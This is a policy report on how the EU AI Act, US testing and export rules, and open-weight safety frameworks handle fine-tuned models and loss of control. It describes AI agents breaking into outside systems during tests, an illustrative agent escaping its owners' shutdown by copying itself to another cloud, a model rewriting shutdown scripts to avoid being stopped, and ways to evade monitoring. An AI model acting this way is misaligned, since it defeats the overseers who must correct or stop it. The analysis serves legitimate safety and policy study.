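
The third case is a possible loophole in which companies avoid the systemic-risk rules by dividing the training among themselves. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft also made a modifier a provider if the combined compute crossed 10^25 operations for the first time. They supported this rule because it would close the loophole. The final section on modifiers omits this rule, so the Commission would have to rely on its general test of significant change or designate the model.

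As in California and New York, a developer that distils a model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher model. But it must count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including data it later discarded.

### The five-person firm's $42 of fine-tuning

One third of 3×10^25 is 10^25 operations, about 170,000 times the 6×10^19 that the firm used. To become a provider under the compute test, the firm would have to fine-tune the model on about 17 trillion tokens instead of 100 million, at a cost of about $7 million instead of $42. If the firm fine-tuned on another 100 million tokens every day and the Commission added all the runs together, the firm would need more than 450 years to reach the threshold.

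The firm can calculate its threshold because it knows the original model's parameter count and number of training tokens. If it didn't, the threshold would instead be 3.3×10^24 operations, still about 56,000 times more than the firm used.

Adding a scaffold doesn't count toward the threshold for a new model, because it involves no training. Endal and colleagues, who are compliance professionals, describe Unique AI, a Swiss company that runs a platform for building financial agents. The company obtained a legal opinion and concluded that it was a distributor in most of its deployments. It gave OpenAI's models instructions, documents and access to databases but didn't alter the models, so it believed the duties for general-purpose models stayed with the original providers. This conclusion is sensible under the Commission's approach, and it means that a company can turn a model into an agent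 without taking on those duties.

### Developers who exclude the EU

A small firm can also become a provider without any fine-tuning. Suppose a developer first supplies its model outside the EU, and another company builds the model into a system that it sells or puts into service in the EU. The guidelines normally treat the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the company that built the system becomes the provider.

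This could apply to the five-person firm if it operated in the EU and the model's licence ruled out use there. The Act counts using a system oneself as putting it into service, so the firm wouldn't need customers. On the Commission's reading, it would then be the provider of a 3×10^25 FLOP model and would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. Five people would struggle to do this properly, and they would probably also be breaching the licence.

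The rule sensibly aims to make somebody responsible for every general-purpose model used in the EU. Without it, a developer could exclude the EU in its licence and leave European users with a model that nobody had assessed. But the rule gives the most demanding duties to a company that may have had no part in training the model and can't see the training data. Oddly, a firm that runs an excluded model unchanged has all the provider duties, while the one-third compute rule gives none to a firm that fine-tunes a permitted model on 10 trillion tokens. The rule will most likely lead careful firms to choose a different model, but less careful firms may never read the licence.

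### Modifications that take little compute

The main criticism of the one-third rule is that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Hacker and Holweg point to evidence that even minimal fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways. Some modifications, such as adding standing instructions or connecting the model to a collection of documents, use no training compute. Endal and colleagues add that modifiers may find it hard to estimate the compute used to train the original model, especially if the developer hasn't published enough information.

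Hacker and Holweg describe a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the law put duties only on original providers, nobody would have to assess the result, because the original developer didn't do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. The one-third rule leaves the same gap when the fine-tuning is small.

They considered three ways to decide whether a modification is substantial. The strictest would treat any fine-tuning as substantial unless tests showed that the risks hadn't materially changed. This fits the risk-based approach of the Act, but many small firms couldn't do the testing. The Commission's approach is much easier to apply, but it misses dangerous modifications that are cheap. Hacker and Holweg prefer a combination, which they call the compute and consequence scanning test:

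1. A modifier that exceeds the one-third line is normally a provider.
2. A modifier below the line carries out a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification.
3. If the review finds major risks, the modifier is a provider despite the low compute.

The review is based on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to detect they would be. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually raise no major concerns, unlike fine-tuning on hate speech. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally be fine, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear regulator might not be. The full systemic-risk duties would apply only if the change in behaviour related to systemic risk.

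This would be an improvement for modifications with fairly obvious dangers, such as deliberately removing a model's safeguards, but it would be less useful for unexpected dangers. The five-person firm would look at its invoices and customer emails, find nothing alarming and conclude that it wasn't a provider. If the fine-tuning had made the model more willing to ignore instructions, probably only testing would reveal it.

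The payment card is a more foreseeable danger, and a good review should identify it. However, Hacker and Holweg generally leave problems in the system around a model to liability law and the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They would treat the builder of a document-retrieval system as a model provider only where the consequences could be catastrophic. By the same reasoning, the firm would probably not become a model provider by building its scaffold.

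Their proposal also divides the testing between the original provider, which would test the base model in general conditions, and the modifier, which would test the modified version in the setting where it will be used. Keeping a copy of the base model would let investigators check which party's work caused a failure. This arrangement would suit the firm reasonably well, since it has both versions and knows its agent's permissions. Hacker and Holweg would also simplify compliance for small companies without removing their liability.

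The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high because it says it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive burdens. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify models instead of developing their own, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that few current modifications may reach the threshold, but it expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

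There is a strong case for exempting firms that make only small changes to a model. If thousands of them each had to run systemic-risk evaluations on nearly identical models, most would do them badly, and the AI Office couldn't check them all. Hacker and Holweg argue, in a different context, that it is cheaper for one developer to deal with a risk at the source than for a thousand companies to do so downstream. But this works only for risks that exist at the source, not for those created when someone later gives the model a payment card.

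The guidelines leave the Commission some room to act because the compute test is only indicative. A modification that used little compute but significantly changed a model's systemic risk could still make the modifier a provider. But in its summary for companies, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, and most firms will reasonably treat that as the rule.

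### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall wouldn't remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

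The first known inquiries concern closed models and very large developers. The AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations during tests, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered these insufficient. On October 9, the day the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other things, whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

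As of December 6, 2026, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The guidelines offer some support for this argument, since they treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run and require providers to manage systemic risk from then on. If a court disagreed, the Act would still cover a developer's finished product, but perhaps not an agent that escapes during testing.

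The AI Office generally prefers to talk to companies before using its formal powers, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It also has limited staff. In 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported. The office would struggle to monitor thousands of small modifiers even if the law covered them.

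Providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models into compliance if those models were on the market before August 2, 2025. Because the Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, this grace period can also apply to a version released today. Endal and colleagues point out that it is unclear what happens when someone other than the provider substantially modifies one of these older models. The modifier might have to comply immediately, using documentation that the original provider doesn't yet have to produce.

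## The US government's 2026 testing programme and its exemption for open models

The US federal government selects models for testing by how well they can hack computer systems, whereas the EU and the states rely mainly on training compute. It also asks developers to take part voluntarily. President Trump postponed signing a broader order planned for May 21, 2026, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

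Trump signed the narrower version on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate a model above the benchmark's threshold a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model meets that threshold and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

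A capability threshold avoids one of the main problems with the state laws, because the NSA could designate a model trained with less than 10^26 operations if it was good enough at hacking. Officials can also update the benchmark without new legislation. But a developer can't work out in advance whether a classified threshold applies to its model, as it can with a compute threshold.

### The June 12 export directive

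On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power, export control. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released these two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that it had done this by midnight.

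According to an article in Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the directive and that none was required to.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. But *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The specific behaviour behind the directive was therefore already available in a model that no US agency could switch off. This doesn't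 show that Kimi K2.7 is as capable at hacking as Mythos 5, because the technique didn't unlock Mythos 5's strongest abilities.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses, and it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could withdraw it in an evening and later fix it for every user.

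### Export law and published weights

Export controls traditionally apply when a controlled item moves from one country to another. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that a hosted model's weights stay on servers in the United States and only access crosses the border. A legal essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that such access is an export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access to technology isn't a "release" of it. The government could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, but its letter named only the models, not any particular answers. Anthropic complied while objecting, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days, so the episode didn't settle whether export controls apply to hosted models.

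In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule excluded any model that had been "published", which in export law means that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that every open-weight model qualifies automatically, although a licence that limits redistribution might make this less certain. According to Tech Policy Press, the government isn't enforcing the control even against closed models.

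Removing the exclusion would help only with future releases, because it would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The government could then try to stop a US developer from posting new weights, although it might face a First Amendment challenge. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

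Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". The R Street Institute says these must be physical, because officials can track equipment by its serial number, while copies of a file are identical and cost almost nothing to make. This suggests focusing on the chips that run models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would also use repositories such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft as chokepoints, because a US ban can reach them. A ban would make a model harder to find and more expensive to run, but would do little to stop people running copies on their own hardware.

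### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the testing framework was final but didn't publish it or give a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials discussed it with leading AI companies the next day, and people familiar with it then described parts of it to reporters.

The framework reportedly covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. *The Wall Street Journal*'s *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it would probably apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Three unnamed people also told POLITICO that open-weight models are exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).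 China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

The June order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so the exemption seems to come entirely from the framework. If so, officials could remove it without a new order. Outsiders can't check the exemption's exact terms. The White House had still not released the framework's text on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September a coalition from the left and right called for its publication, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

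Companies may feel they have little choice about taking part. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls. The June directive made that threat credible for companies with hosted models. The threat is weaker against a developer that has already published its weights, because there is no service to suspend.

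### Chinese open models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights 11 days later (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The reported framework applies only to US models, so it doesn't cover the Chinese ones.

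MacCarthy writes that some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of US models without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) interprets this as a complaint about trade and intellectual property. A restriction designed to punish copying would cover models based on how they were trained, so it would miss equally risky models trained without copying.

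The Commerce Department's Entity List is also a poor fit. US companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to listed organisations, but the list doesn't generally stop Americans from downloading what those organisations publish. The department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under a permissive licence on June 13, 2026, the day after the directive to Anthropic, and advertised it as available across borders.

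Limits on government procurement would affect agencies and their suppliers, but not a private firm that sells to neither. A ban on all use in the United States would go further, and many companies would obey it, but the government has no list of who holds a copy of an open model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Officials would have to find each copy or rely on its owner to delete it.

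### Reasons for the exemption and objections to it

Competition with China is probably the main reason for the exemption. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already included measures to encourage open models, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. If the government made it harder to release American open models, users around the world might build on Chinese ones instead. An article in Just Security argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases and developer networks spread innovation globally. MacCarthy acknowledges that open models also promote competition and help businesses adapt AI to specialised uses. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, campaigned on similar grounds against restrictions on Chinese open models, and MacCarthy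 credits them with part of the exemption.

Another reason is that open models are less capable. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. That delay helps cybersecurity somewhat, because defenders can use the closed models to find and fix vulnerabilities before comparable open ones arrive. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate those fixes. But an open model as capable as the closed ones the government tests today could be available for anyone to download, untested, about half a year later. Better-defended servers would make it harder for a model to escape, but they wouldn't make it any more likely to follow instructions.

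MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights shouldn't exempt it from testing. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, doing so would exempt that version from the review, even though Meta would be less able to correct a fault after the release.

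Testing an open model could help users who have no reason to remove its safeguards, such as the five-person firm. If testing led the developer to correct a tendency to ignore instructions, the firm would start with a better model, although its own fine-tuning might weaken the correction. Critics usually object that testing safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes, but this concern is about users who want to do harm. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That is only partly convincing, since the provider of a closed model can monitor customers and cut them off.

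MacCarthy also thinks that exempting open models weakens the US position in talks with China on AI risks. If the United States instead made safety testing a condition of access to its market for these models too, it would have something to offer China in those talks.

### Hacking ability and loss of control

The June order does not mention loss of control. Hacking ability is relevant to that risk, because an agent that can break into other computers is harder to contain. But loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report* describes it, also requires propensity and opportunity. A model that is mediocre at hacking could be more inclined to ignore its owner than one that excels at it.

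Anthropic's commitments to the government have a similar emphasis. The company promised officials early access to test its models and safeguards. It is also drafting a shared scale with other companies for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards. The scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easily someone can find it and turn it into an attack. These criteria are sensible for assessing human attackers, but they don't cover what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Government testers could examine that during their 30 days, but the order doesn't direct them to.

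The programme doesn't cover the five-person firm's model, whether an American or a Chinese company developed it, because the weights are open. Without the exemption, the model would still need state-of-the-art hacking ability to qualify. The agent escaped without hacking, by opening an account with a second cloud company using a budget the firm had given it. Even a thorough pre-release review would have taken place before the firm fine-tuned the model or wrote its scaffold. The firm would have no occasion to volunteer for testing either, because it doesn't release models.

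An export directive wouldn't help much more. The original developer cannot disable the firm's copy, and the firm is already trying to shut it down. The exclusion for published weights might not cover the firm's derivative, which is unpublished. But at 3×10^25 operations, the derivative is well below the 10^26 threshold in the 2025 rule. A directive to the second cloud company might stop the copy, if officials knew which company it was.

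The order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But if the escaped copy broke into a stranger's server, prosecutors would struggle to bring a case against the firm, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires that someone acted knowingly or intentionally.

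## Frontier safety frameworks: the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework for open models

Under the federal programme, government testers would see a model once, shortly before release. A developer's own frontier safety framework can cover the model for longer, from the first training plans to incidents after release. But many measures in these frameworks depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers.

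### How a framework works

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 7, 2026, shows the usual structure. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties. For each outcome it works out threat scenarios, or ways the outcome could come about, and the capabilities a model would need to contribute. It then tests the model, typically before adding safeguards, and assigns a risk level:

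- Moderate or lower: the model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario, so Meta can deploy it.
- High: deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, so Meta must first reduce the risk to moderate.
- Critical: even continued development could contribute to a scenario, or the model would be essential to one and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Meta must bring the risk down before it continues.

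Under the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Meta would have stopped developing a critical-risk model and withheld a high-risk one. It can now proceed with either if it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk far enough. More models should now count as high-risk, because the earlier test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. But release decisions now depend more on safeguards, and several common safeguards stop working once the weights are public.

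Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* to address this problem on behalf of Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They started from a general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and looked for measures that depend on the developer still controlling access to the model. The table shows what happens to common measures after an open release.

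| Measure | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Restricting who can use the model | Ends once copies circulate |
| Monitoring use | The developer can't see private copies |
| Rolling back or correcting a release | Reaches only people who install the new version |
| Screening requests and responses with a second model | Works only if the deployer runs it |
| Training the model to behave safely | Stays in the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken or remove it |
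| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Lasts well, though users can supply the missing information |
| Testing before release | Still possible, but must anticipate modified versions |

Filtering is among the most durable of these measures, because a later user can't reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. It is most useful where harm depends on specialist knowledge, as with biological weapons. It probably does much less to prevent loss of control. The five-person firm's agent escaped by opening a cloud account and copying files, and many customers want an agent that can do both.

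### Loss of control in Meta's and xAI's frameworks

Meta added loss of control in the second version of its framework. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, Meta reserves the term for cases in which people cannot feasibly regain control, but it also requires that the system have potential for significant real-world impact. The framework focuses on two means of control that could fail, rather than listing possible disasters. Meta's ability to evaluate a model before deployment fails if new abilities appear faster than staff can test them or if the model behaves differently in tests. Its ability to monitor a model in operation fails if the model disables the monitors or learns to avoid them.

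Meta first checks for fairly basic abilities, such as consistently completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. Leading models now pass that check easily. A model that passes any of the checks then takes harder tests, such as identifying a monitoring system and getting around it undetected.

Meta also considers how inclined a model is to misbehave. Its illustrative thresholds are at least 40% on MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by agents. The AI company xAI used MASK too. Its framework set the limit for loss of control at a dishonesty rate below 50%, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices. If Meta's figure is the share of honest answers, it allows dishonesty in up to 60% of cases. MASK pressures models to lie, so these rates don't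 predict everyday behaviour, but they are lenient limits for an agent that can spend money. The institute found no public framework for three of the companies it reviewed.

Meta applies its standards to both open and closed releases. Before an open release, it assumes that adversaries can retrain the model, so it fine-tunes the model to estimate the most dangerous performance they could achieve. This is a sensible test for misuse but is less suited to accidents. A firm that fine-tunes the model on its invoices may weaken a safeguard unintentionally, in a way that a search for maximum capability doesn't reveal.

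Meta's planned measures against loss of control include better detection of dangerous behaviour during deployment and research on keeping models easy to monitor. Meta can't run its detection systems on other people's machines. The five-person firm could run its own detection systems, but the framework doesn't require it to, because it binds only Meta.

The framework mentions the kind of escape that happened at the firm, in which an agent acquires resources and replicates itself. However, Meta lists this as an "emerging" outcome because it considers the available tests too immature. It therefore sets no threshold for self-replication, so a model's ability to copy itself would not, on its own, delay an open release.

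### The four dimensions of the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues covers only open models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous domain. They recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier, to avoid burdening the rest of the open-model community. The framework is guidance for developers and carries no penalties. It assesses risk along four dimensions.

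A model's deployment environment includes where people use it, what it connects to and who oversees it. A closed model's provider can impose the same conditions on every customer, but the same open model might run in a hospital, a bank and someone's home, with different permissions in each.

Threat sources include malicious users, human error and misalignment in the model itself. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use or modify an open model into four groups by their resources:

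- ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools;
- skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on a single machine;
- professional teams that can retrain it fully and build agents;
- organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's.

The five-person firm roughly fits the second group, although it also builds agents. These groups affect one another because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

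Enabling capability means the abilities that make a particular harm possible. A developer can assess a closed model as customers will receive it, with its safeguards running. For an open model, Tse and colleagues would assess the greatest capability that a well-resourced group could get from the weights through fine-tuning.

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Open release can increase it by giving defenders a model they can adapt and run themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.AI's open GLM 5.2 to fight an attacker after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Tse and colleagues caution that such benefits reduce the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain access to better models.

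These dimensions lead to the argument that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose a developer scores hacking ability from 0 to 100 and accepts a closed model that scores up to 60. If fine-tuning could add 10 points, an open model would need to score 50 or less to stay within the same limit. The developer should set the open model's limit below 50, because it can't watch for attacks or ban attackers.

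The numbers here are invented, and Tse and colleagues don't provide real ones. They recommend judging overall whether the risk from the first three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. This is reasonable given how little anyone can measure, but a developer keen to release a model could easily conclude that society is resilient enough. Resilience also varies between countries and over time, while an open release is worldwide and permanent.

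### The decision to leave out loss of control

Tse and colleagues list misuse and accidents among the risks that open release can make worse. They leave out loss of control because they see "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates" it compared with closed release. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

They do keep the loss-of-control red lines, or unacceptable outcomes, from the companion framework, and a developer that follows their advice would suspend the release of any model that crossed one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote the companion framework, also tests for the underlying behaviours. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and scheming. The omission therefore mainly affects models that haven't crossed a red line. Their framework doesn't analyse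 how unmonitored use or later modification of these models might lead to loss of control.

Meta takes a similar position, writing that loss of control "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment", including use inside the company. It offers no data for this, although the 2026 break-ins show that keeping weights private does not guarantee control.

### The 2026 break-ins and the case for the decision

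Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

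Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Google's Gemini also got into real companies' systems during tests. Google's case became public in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) names the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face as one of two episodes that made the debate about open models more urgent, even though that model was closed.

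These incidents support Tse and colleagues' decision in two ways. The models with the strongest hacking skills are closed, so their developers' tests are a likely place for serious break-ins to begin. And the immediate cause at Anthropic was a badly isolated test environment, which can happen whether or not outsiders can download the weights.

In the forum post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues more broadly that the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. But danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves open models, argues that today's open models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work for long enough to start this process, and that companies outside the frontier lack the computing power. On this view, the necessary remedy would be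 to stop frontier AI development, which doesn't require banning open models.

This is a good reason to worry most about frontier laboratories when the concern is human extinction, or what Stix and colleagues call "strict" loss of control. It has little bearing on the smaller failures on their scale. The five-person firm's agent didn't need to improve itself or any other model to keep running after its owner tried to stop it. The argument also concerns the immediate future, and Hedlin cites an estimate that open models are only months behind in cyber capability.

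### Missing evidence and missing observation

The absence of evidence should count for little if nobody is in a position to collect it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that open release makes loss of control worse. If such an effect would have produced public evidence by now with 90% probability, finding none should lower their estimate to about 9%. If that probability was only 10%, their estimate should fall only to about 47%.

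The second case is probably more realistic for small operators. Anthropic had records of its tests and staff to review them. A firm might never notice that its agent had copied itself to another server, and the laws covered so far would rarely require it to report the escape if it did notice. The break-ins at large companies therefore reflect where people look for dangerous behaviour as well as where it occurs.

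Tse and colleagues acknowledge that methods for monitoring open models after release are still underdeveloped. They suggest indirect methods, such as tracking patterns of abuse on similar hosted models, checking publicly available derivatives and sharing incident warnings. These could reveal some kinds of misuse but would be unlikely to detect one misbehaving agent on a rented machine. If loss of control can be added to the framework only with better evidence, somebody will have to run experiments to get that evidence.

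Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but couldn't edit or veto, compares an open-weight model with and without additional guardrails. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and in 12% with them. It was less capable in dangerous domains than the best open models, and it showed only limited ability to replicate itself or act covertly for long periods.

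The comparison is inconclusive. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, particularly on the benchmark for resisting shutdown, and Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results. The difference in results came from the guardrails, which a deployer can also add to an open model. A closed model's provider can require guardrails for every customer, but someone who downloads a model's weights can leave them out to save money or because they don't know they need them. This is at least some evidence that open release can make loss of control more likely.

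The risks that Tse and colleagues do include are also hard to reconcile with treating open release as neutral for loss of control. Under accidents, they note that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. They also warn that many applications can inherit a flaw from the same base model, including an ability to game monitoring. Either could lead to loss of control, though they don't use that term for it. They list misalignment as a threat source too, and say that open release widens every category of threat source.

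### Starting a failure and stopping it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating loss of control as a single event. Under Meta's definition, people must lose control and be unable to regain it, so its probability is

P(loss of control) = P(failure starts) × P(no recovery, given that it starts)

Open release can increase the risk of loss of control even if it never makes a model more likely to misbehave, because failures may be harder to recover from. To use invented rates again, suppose a failure starts in one of every 1,000 deployments, whether the model is open or closed. If people can't recover from 2% of failures with closed models and 10% with open ones, loss of control occurs in 2 of every 100,000 closed deployments and 10 of every 100,000 open ones.

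Recovery is likely to be harder with open weights, because an agent with its own copy of the model doesn't depend on a provider that can block its account. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that loss of control remains a global problem while capable open models circulate, however careful companies such as Anthropic are with their own models. Many of those open models have few guardrails.

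The comparison could go the other way for the most capable systems. A closed model that escaped inside a frontier laboratory might be better at hiding and have access to far more computing power than a small firm could rent. The provider would also be unable to shut it down if it had copied its weights elsewhere. For now, the most severe loss of control is more likely to begin at a large laboratory, while smaller failures are probably harder to end with open models. Tse and colleagues would do better to include loss of control in their risk list and say that the evidence on how often it begins is weak.

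The developer of a model such as the five-person firm's could then test how the model responds to shutdown after ordinary fine-tuning, and include guardrails and shutdown instructions with the download. If the developer later published corrected weights, the firm would have to repeat its $42 of fine-tuning to benefit from them. The copy at the second cloud company would still use the old weights.

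## Fine-tuned copies of open models

Fine-tuning an open-weight model changes its weights, so a fine-tuned copy may behave differently from the model the developer tested before release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists for testing derivatives before people use them, and that the gap between the tested model and the models in use widens with each generation of copies.

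Open models have many modified copies. Hugging Face held 2,669,509 public model repositories of all kinds on February 28, 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small language models. Some copies are modified again, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads to models that had gone through at least two rounds of modification.

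Developers can find some fine-tuned copies of their open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) traces derivatives through a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model. But the tag doesn't show how a derivative behaves, and a copy that nobody uploads has no tag. The developer's own test results don't show how copies behave either. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, reports results for a family of open models on 88 safety tasks in chat and 311 tasks as agents, but those results are for the weights that the developer released.

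A closed model's provider can detect harmful changes that customers make through its fine-tuning service and withdraw the resulting models, but the original developer of the open model that the five-person firm fine-tuned cannot do either.

A little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour because the model already has most of the abilities involved, and the training only has to change which ones it uses and when. As a result, a fine-tuned copy may refuse fewer harmful requests, become more capable, or behave badly without being asked to. These changes affect the risk of loss of control in different ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

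### Fewer refusals

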